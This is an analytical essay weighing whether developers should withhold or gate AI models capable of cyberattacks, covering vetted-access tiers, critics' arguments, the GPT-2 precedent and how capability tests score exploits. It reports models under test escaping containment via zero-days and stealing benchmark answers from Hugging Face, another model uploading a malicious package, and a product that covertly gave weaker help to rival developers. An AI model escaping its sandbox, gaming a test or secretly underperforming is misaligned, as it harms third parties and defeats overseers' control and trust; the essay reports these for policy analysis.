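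Fable's gate also differs in that it blocks exploit development for the general public whether or not a user claims to have permission, so it doesn't depend on guessing intent. Anthropic accepts that legitimate and harmful uses differ only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and says it will block such work until it can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. It identifies those people by vetting them.

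Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it unblocks | User limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | 75 |
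| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier Glasswing's members are moving to. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in all three tiers.

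The OALABS intruder would have found this scheme much harder to get past. Anyone can claim to be an authorised tester in a chat window, but to get a model's help with exploits, he would have needed an organisation that could pass the checks for Red Team Access, or control of an account that already had it. Anthropic tries to prevent account theft by requiring strong login protection, background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

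Vetting establishes who the user is, but Anthropic still relies on the organisation's word that a particular test is authorised. An employee of an approved firm could use the same access to attack a target that never agreed to be tested. Anthropic keeps records of the traffic to detect such misuse and withdraw access, but the damage may already have happened by then.

Vetting new models also doesn't stop attackers from using help they can already get elsewhere. Uren argues that this intruder could now automate his attacks just as well with an open-weight model on his own computer.

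The developers also have to choose whom to trust. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how this gives them power over security companies, whose competitive position now depends partly on which models they can use. Anthropic says it may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or whose legal environment could let someone force them to share access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they will exclude some honest applicants.

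In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to build the model into existing defensive products, which would give indirect access to organisations without the staff to apply for the model or use it themselves. Under Anthropic's current rules for such products, a hospital could benefit from the model's work without being able to direct it or see its raw output. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, but those who develop exploits can't apply for the tier that allows this work unless they join or set up an organisation.

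## The case that restriction fails and weakens defenders

Withholding or gating a model can work only if the developer's decisions affect what attackers can do. Some critics argue that attackers now manage well enough without frontier models, and others that attackers never lacked what these models provide. Another objection is that one of the most serious AI break-ins of 2026 came out of a developer's own testing, which rules about public release don't cover. On all these views, restriction mainly hinders defenders, because they follow the rules.

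### Ordinary hacking without a frontier model

By June 2026, Uren had concluded that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". His main example is a man who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He typed vague requests, and Claude researched exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected the data. Uren thinks the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 would now do the job as well. He also cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive with both closed models on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

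This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The intruder used closed models, so his case shows what AI can do for an unskilled criminal, but not that an open model would have been enough. Uren also concedes that attackers can't simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that the gains so far have gone to expert users.

Uren finds support in a call to action issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It urges organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten access, rehearse for break-ins and use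 AI in their own defence. Uren takes this as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. But the statement takes no position on restricting models, and someone who expected a restriction to work for six months could give the same advice.

The autumn attacks support Uren's argument better than his own examples do. In August, a Chinese security engineer published Artex, a free program that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI found Artex let people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attacks gained privileged access in under three hours. The alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists the theft of about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions.

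On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were working faster and at lower cost largely because of frameworks such as Artex, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold model access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2026, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*).

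The resold access complicates Uren's argument, because some of these attackers were probably still using closed models. A developer that caught the resellers would cut off that access.

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over a capability harder than ordinary hacking. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 real flaws into working exploits. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results in which Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times, GPT-5.4 54 times, and every other model fewer than 15 times. So Uren's argument shows that restricting the best models won't stop most everyday cybercrime, but it is much weaker evidence about new exploits against well-defended targets.

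Even a temporary delay can be worth having. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) answer the objection that controls on AI models are futile by arguing that a restriction which ultimately fails still "fails slowly". They are concerned with countries that suffer in the meantime because they have lost access to the best models, but the delay would also hold back attackers.

Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, by putting less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the US government should lead this work by measuring how exposed systems are, testing how they hold up under attack and shortening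 recovery times. AI companies can find flaws and write fixes, but someone still has to install those fixes on fragile, understaffed systems that can never be switched off. Almost none of this conflicts with restricting a model for a while, and Ji and Lohn call such restrictions temporary rather than useless.

### Attackers who already had ways in

Joshua Saxe, drawing on a long career in computer security, argues more broadly in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that a lack of new zero-days isn't what holds attackers back. When his employers had testers try to break in, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. He says every organisation has far more weaknesses than it has time to fix, so attackers can generally get in when they choose to. If they had needed new zero-days, AI tools would have caused a flood of breaches, and Saxe sees none. He accepts that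 many break-ins go unnoticed, but thinks a surge would have been visible because intruders can't achieve much inside a network without occasionally being seen.

Defenders, however, have a lot to gain. Saxe hopes for a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, finding and fixing weaknesses that nobody has time for now. Someone first has to build reliable defensive products on top of the models, and he thinks this will happen only if as many people as possible can experiment with them, including junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students. So he objects to gates like Fable's as well as outright bans.

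His first step proves less than he needs, because the success of professional testers shows that skilled people can get in but doesn't show that attackers have enough skilled people. Anthropic's case rests on a shortage of skilled attackers, which could hold attackers back however many flaws they have to choose from.

### What the missing surge shows

For months, official reports supported Saxe's claim that no surge had come. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published on 22 September, reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, although the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

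However, attacks were already increasing. Infosecurity Magazine's *44% Surge in App Exploits as AI Speeds Up Cyber-Attacks, IBM Finds* (2026) reports that attacks on public-facing applications rose 44% in IBM's data for 2025, and the number of publicly disclosed extortion victims rose about 12%.

The absence of a surge is also weak evidence when attackers could not freely use the strongest models. As an invented example, suppose the chance of seeing no surge is 90% if Saxe is right, and 80% if he is wrong but the strongest models are out of attackers' reach. Seeing no surge then favours his view by only 9 to 8. If he were wrong and everyone had those models, the chance of no surge might be just 20%. Seeing no surge after an open release would therefore be much stronger evidence, favouring his view by 9 to 2.

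One partial test supports Saxe's view. Anyone could use Opus 4.6 to find flaws without cyber restrictions, and no flood of breaches followed. This suggests that difficulty finding flaws was not what limited attackers. But Opus 4.6 was poor at building exploits, so its release provides little evidence about the effects of releasing a model that builds them well.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in late November supports part of Saxe's argument and undermines another part. The agency found that attackers were using no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Similarly, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google observed an AI framework exploiting already patched flaws without human input. Attackers evidently had enough ways in, as Saxe says. But AI-assisted attacks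 still rose once they took less work, which is what one would expect if attackers had been short of labour.

How far breaches rose overall is less clear, since attackers may have used AI for some break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. A string of outages at banks and other large organisations also began that autumn, around the time of the FBI's alert, but these should not be counted because no evidence linked them to Artex (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

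Saxe's claim that defenders benefit most faces a more direct challenge. Dave Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and Martin reports that Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent crashes one of its servers, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a target's server loses only that target. Saxe himself says that useful defensive systems will take an "enormous amount of innovation". This fits Anthropic's expectation that attackers might gain first and defenders later. The remaining disagreement is over whether a few hundred vetted organisations can innovate fast enough without the hobbyists and students.

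### Metasploit, fuzzing and encryption

Saxe also argues from history. People raised the same fears about fuzzing, about Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, and about Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools installed. He says that in each case the argument that dual-use tools benefit defenders won because it was correct. He also cites the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption.

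Encryption is the weakest comparison because it protects information rather than breaking into systems. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a narrower lesson from it. Controls on encryption failed because researchers published the knowledge and programmers shared the software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Open-weight models spread in the same way. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the precedent is of little use in judging whether a developer can restrict one.

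Metasploit and fuzzers are closer precedents because they help people attack, but they leave much of the work to the user. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a person then has to work out whether it is exploitable. A model like Mythos Preview can do both and continue to the complete attack, so a precedent in which skilled users kept the advantage may not hold for it.

Artex is a more recent comparison. The NCSC says that frameworks of this kind were originally for authorised security testing, as Metasploit is, but criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex within months. Its developer removed the original in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and that about 90% of them first appeared after the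 removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the tool may yet prove useful for defence, though four months is too short a time to tell.

Saxe would open frontier models to the widest possible range of defenders and bring more people with hands-on security experience into policy discussions. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it. That is reasonable for a hosted model, because its developer can tighten access when attacks rise, though only after some of them have happened. Waiting for evidence is much riskier with open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

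### Release as the wrong point of control

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a different objection. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a stronger prototype it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software packages.

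The models found a zero-day in that service, used it to get into OpenAI's wider research network, and kept moving until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they used stolen credentials and further zero-days to run code on its servers and took the answers from its live database. Restricting who may use a released model would not have prevented any of this.

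Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible for the attack. Its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands, but the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the material. They instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and the attack data never left the company.

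Willison thought this showed that limits on models risk making software less safe. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy centre CEPA, concludes that restriction at best delays attackers and at worst puts defenders at a disadvantage. He overstates the case when he says the open model defused the danger, because Hugging Face describes using it to investigate the attack, not to stop it. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

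Woodward and Rogoyski think the models in this episode did as instructed. They were told to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of the press coverage misread this, and that saying the models had "gone rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Much of the near-term risk therefore lies in how organisations contain and deploy models, while regulators concentrate on the terms of public release.

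Containment is only part of the explanation, though. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its own models reached real systems during tests meant to be offline. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also considers the model's recklessness a separate failure.

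Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. To supporters of restriction, this suggests that developers should use such safeguards more widely, including internally. But developers can't leave them on during every test, because testers can't learn what a blocked model is able to do. Better isolation also wouldn't remove the original reason for restricting release, which is that a public model with the same abilities would reach people who want to cause harm.

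The best answer that supporters of restriction have to the refusals is trusted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the attack, and a company that had enrolled beforehand might not have met the same refusals. For a company that had not enrolled, even a two-day approval would have come late, because this intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own servers. They can do so only because some developers publish their weights. If every developer had restricted its models, Hugging Face would have had to depend on advance approval.

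Woodward and Rogoyski would keep some control over access but change what it covers. They want organisations that run AI agents to give the agents narrow permissions, separate their networks and monitor them closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. They also want governments to publish their criteria for restricting a model, and developers to keep access open for incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure in allied countries when they cut off everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

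## The case that restriction is symbolic or self-serving

Uren and Saxe object to restriction because they think it doesn't work. Other critics doubt the reasons developers give for it. They say Anthropic exaggerated the danger for publicity, that it was short of computing power, that it wants rules that would burden its competitors, or that a restriction lasting two months was only a gesture. People often make these charges together, but each needs different evidence. A company can be short of computing power and have a dangerous model. It can also sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be wrong.

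### Publicity

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also said that some of the safety concerns were real.

NewsX reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in reply to a company that said small models could find many of the same flaws. This accuses Anthropic of being wrong rather than lying. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a financial motive, in a part of their analysis they describe as more speculative. Developers need enormous investment to train their models, and warnings of danger may help them look like leaders in a field where rivals can easily catch up.

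Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI companies play down their real fears more often than they exaggerate them. He thinks a false claim about hacking would fail because others can check it, and that Anthropic would have got far more attention by releasing the model. His last point is debatable because limited access can itself make a product feel more important, as PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* points out.

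### Computing power and prices

On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) told investors in *The Compute Confession* that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers. Lee (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has said its motive was purely safety.

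The business analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Anthropic had a business reason to restrict Mythos. The company was already struggling to serve its existing models, and chips running Mythos couldn't be used for them. It therefore made sense to sell Mythos to a few organisations that could pay high prices.

Limited access also made the model harder to copy through distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Denying them access to Mythos would help Anthropic keep its prices up. Thompson still supported using the model to fix flaws before attackers found them.

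### Rules that burden competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written to suit themselves. Altman hinted at this motive when he said fear is an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few "trustworthy people". *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a wider charge from critics, who say that large developers use safety and competition with China to argue for rules that only they can afford to follow, and that open-weight developers would then disappear.

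Anthropic has not asked for a ban on open-weight models. It wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with smaller developers exempt. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. It also notes that a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

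Withholding Mythos Preview put no legal burden on anyone, so it is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Fable 5 provides better evidence that Anthropic was willing to restrict competitors. At launch, the model was designed to give worse help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and it expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It stopped hiding the limit a day after launch (Goldman, 2026), and Fable now openly passes such requests to Opus 4.8. Secrecy may have made the limit harder to evade, but it also meant that paying customers could get deliberately weakened work without knowing.

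In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson concludes from this episode that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should build frontier models. That goes further than the evidence, because the limit covered one product and competitors could use other products. The episode does show Anthropic giving a safety reason for a restriction that also protected its business.

### A restriction of nine weeks

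Fable 5 came out only nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Thompson says this makes him sympathetic to the cynics, and asks why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. But he accepts that the cautious launch was probably justified.

Only vetted users got the version that would build exploits, which partly answers the claim that the restriction was symbolic. But within days, someone reported a way around the public version's safeguard.

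The timing is still awkward for Anthropic, which released Fable just 18 days after saying that no company had strong enough safeguards. In between, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which Goldman dates to just over a week before the launch. The safeguards may have been nearly finished in May, or commercial pressure may have changed what Anthropic considered good enough. Anthropic could have made this much easier to judge by publishing in April the test its safeguards would have to pass.

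### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics of the Mythos launch often compare it with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a version with about 124 million parameters and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

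OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks.

Academics reacted mostly negatively when OpenAI withheld the large GPT-2 model, and some charged that it only wanted media hype, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, called the decision a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia objected that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model's results before researchers had, according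 to The Next Web. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, even though this particular model was not especially risky.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, the gaps between versions allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with outside partners.

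By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Some cooperated with the delay. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others.

Two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how the pair, who had never worked on language models before, trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding the model offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

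OpenAI's partners found some grounds for concern about GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. Cornell researchers found that people rated the credibility of its text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, although it had earlier said that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

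When it released the full model, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was needed, since the public had only smaller versions for most of the nine months. But a full-sized copy had been available since August, and no obvious harm had followed by November.

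By then, other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give researchers a test case of a complete staged release. The last stage of the restriction was therefore symbolic by OpenAI's own account, though it may have been useful as practice.

### What carries over to 2026

The Mythos Preview case resembles the GPT-2 case in several ways. According to their developers, both models gained worrying skills through general training. Both developers also expected others to catch up. In each case, a warning of danger brought enormous publicity, but most researchers could not check the warning because they had no access to the model.

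OpenAI and Anthropic had very different evidence of danger. OpenAI could describe plausible misuse but was unsure whether it would happen. Anthropic had working exploits for real software, and the maintainers of some of that software had confirmed and fixed the flaws.

A delay can also achieve more against software flaws than against fake text. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a 2019 essay urging the company to publish GPT-2, Hugh Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop did little damage because everyone learned that photographs could be fake. Publicity about Mythos can prompt a hospital to repair its software, but the hospital is no safer until someone makes the repairs. Zhang put physical weapons in a separate class where restricting access may be the only protection, and hacking doesn't fit neatly into either class.

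Mythos also appears harder to copy than GPT-2 was. Two students could reproduce GPT-2 in months, while Mowshowitz expected only a handful of companies to match Mythos within a year. OpenAI's staged release meant publishing GPT-2's weights, whereas Anthropic could keep Mythos's weights private and block some uses.

### Checking the motive against the record

Anthropic's conduct is useful evidence of its sincerity only where a sincere developer and an insincere one would have acted differently. Publicising the launch, for example, is not useful evidence, because both would have done it.

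Outside testing makes it very hard to maintain that Anthropic made up the danger of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic could still have overstated it. A developer that had invented the danger would have kept outside testers away, but Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model. It became the first to take over the institute's simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the results at least partly support the restriction.

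In September, however, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A developer that decides who may test its models can refuse when the results might be inconvenient. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed having a neutral board choose who gets early access instead. Testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying about losing access.

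Anthropic also spent money on Glasswing's usage credits, so the shelter Altman described was mostly free at first. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and they get large customers used to the product. Giving up two months of public sales would have been a bigger sacrifice. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the public, though, it gave up much less than it seemed to. A computing shortage would therefore weaken the evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though it has no bearing on whether the model was dangerous.

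A chip shortage does not explain the form of the restriction very well. A company that only wanted to ration its chips could have raised its prices and sold access for any purpose. Anthropic instead gave away computing time and limited its use to security work.

Competitors' choices are also evidence against the idea that a shortage of computing capacity fully explains Anthropic's decision. OpenAI told investors in April that it had added capacity faster than Anthropic, according to the Bloomberg report that Stratechery quotes. It still restricted Astra's cyber abilities in September, despite Altman's remarks about fear-based marketing. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon's cyber abilities too. Both companies may have been copying a successful sales technique, though refusing customers' requests risks losing business. Their example supports blocking dangerous uses more than withholding an entire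 model, which is the part of Anthropic's decision that a shortage could explain.

The timing of the wider release fits both accounts. By June, Anthropic had better safeguards, and it sold Mythos 5 for less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which suggests that such a model had become cheaper to run or that capacity had grown. Fable also launched with a gate strict enough to interfere with some paying customers' ordinary work, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to accept. Most likely, Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks, and a shortage of computing power meant it had less to lose by acting on that worry.

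### Why a commercial motive would not settle the matter

Anthropic's finances don't change what Mythos can do or how quickly defenders can make repairs. Similarly, if an airline grounds a plane that has a cracked engine and few tickets sold, the engine is still cracked even though the airline saves money.

Motive affects how much to trust a claim that nobody else can check. A developer with nothing to gain might announce a danger 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. Someone who had thought the danger was as likely as not should then be 90% confident after hearing the announcement. If a developer that profits from alarm would announce real dangers just as often but false ones 60% of the time, its announcement should raise that person's confidence only to 60%. An independent test would be equally informative in both cases.

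In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei attributes suspicion of AI companies to decades of public distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Whatever the cause, developers can answer this suspicion better with outside tests than with assurances about their intentions.

Anthropic's leaders would have a conflict of interest even if they were sincere about safety. Thompson believes they are sincere, and he compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. He worries that people convinced of their own good intentions will find it easy to justify decisions that give them more power.

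## Whether dangerous skills arise from general training

Whether hacking skill came as a by-product of general training doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Outsiders can't inspect the training, but they can examine how much of writing an exploit is ordinary programming, and compare models that Anthropic says it kept away from security tasks during training with one that may have been trained on some.

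### The programming inside an exploit

Much of the work is ordinary, as the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg illustrates. The software splits each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Carlini and colleagues explain that FFmpeg first fills this table with the number 65,535, meaning "no slice yet". Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice has that number. But someone can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg reaches that slice, it treats an empty entry as part of it and writes data outside the memory it set aside.

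To spot this, a reader has to know how large each stored number can get, remember what the special value means, follow it through several pieces of code, and work out what happens when a number reaches its limit. Programmers do the same when they track down a crash. Carlini and colleagues describe the model working similarly. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging code if needed, and tries again.

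Developing an exploit also takes persistence, as long software projects do. One of the tests described below allows a model 300 turns per attempt, and a model that loses track of its plan after 50 will probably fail however well it reads code.

Training a model on programming should also make it better at hacking, because it has no separate set of parameters for each job. If training makes the model better at predicting what a program will do, it can use that ability to repair the program or to break into it.

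Some parts of exploiting software flaws, though, have little in common with ordinary programming. Few programmers need to arrange a computer's memory so that a stray write lands on a chosen spot, or to defeat a defence that randomises memory locations. If general training produces hacking skills because they overlap with ordinary programming, it should help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

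Suppose an exploit takes seven ordinary programming steps and three specialist ones. A model that gets each ordinary step right 80% of the time and each specialist step right 50% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts. If general training raises the rate for ordinary steps to 97% and leaves the specialist steps at 50%, the model succeeds in 10% of attempts. That is a large improvement without any security training, but the specialist steps now limit the model. If the rate for those steps also rises to 80%, the model succeeds in 41% of attempts.

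### Sudden jumps and how tests score them

Researchers were arguing about unplanned abilities well before Mythos. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

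In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, the score of a model that improves steadily on each digit will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also made image models appear to gain sudden abilities just by scoring them more harshly.

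Their argument is about how abilities are measured, and it is consistent with larger models being able to do things smaller ones can't. For hacking, it is useful to score both finished exploits and partial progress. An incomplete exploit gives an attacker no control over the target, so counting only finished exploits is a better measure of danger, while partial credit gives earlier warning.

The cyber tests of 2026 show the effect. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches on the way to arbitrary code execution. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 reached an average of 5.56 milestones per attempt and Opus 5 reached 10.14, less than double. The number of complete exploits on the same test rose from 2 to 99.

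Partial results from the Opus models also gave some warning in a test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 got at least partway to an exploit in 35.2% of attempts and finished one in 1.2%. Opus 4.8 got at least partway in 68.8% and finished one in 8.8%. A tester who counted only finished exploits would have judged both models weak and missed that the rate of at least partial success had nearly doubled.

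Giving partial credit doesn't remove every jump in scores, because some steps are much harder than the ones before them. Cheng and colleagues found that all the models they ran on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards could start manipulating memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox, which it did in more than half of the 41 cases.

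Small gains also multiply over a long attack. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued the earlier pattern of improvement on capture-the-flag tasks but made a significant advance on multi-step attacks. The model was still roughly seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen cyber tests, so the scoring explains only part of its lead.

Progress looks smoother when measured by how much money models can steal in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues had Anthropic's models attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The total the models could take doubled about every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled about every 0.7 months since. By this measure, Mythos Preview continued a very fast trend. But the test has only 12 contracts, so one or two large ones can change the total greatly.

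### Do hazard scores follow general scores?

If dangerous skills come with general ability, models that do well on ordinary tests should also do well on tests of dangerous skills. Richard Ren and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper on what safety tests measure. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general score. Models with higher general scores also did better on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

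A model that can answer an exam question about exploits may not be able to build one, though. We also can't tell from the correlation what causes it. Newer models tend to be larger and to get more data and more training on all kinds of tasks, possibly including security work. Hazard scores and general scores would then rise together even if developers had deliberately trained all of the hacking skill.

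The UK institute's results raise the same difficulty. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon after Mythos Preview and found the two about equally good at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI saw this as part of a wider trend in which attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. The fact that two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other fits that view. But AISI tested finished models, and OpenAI also trains models specifically for security, so we can't assume that GPT-5.5's attack skills came from general training alone.

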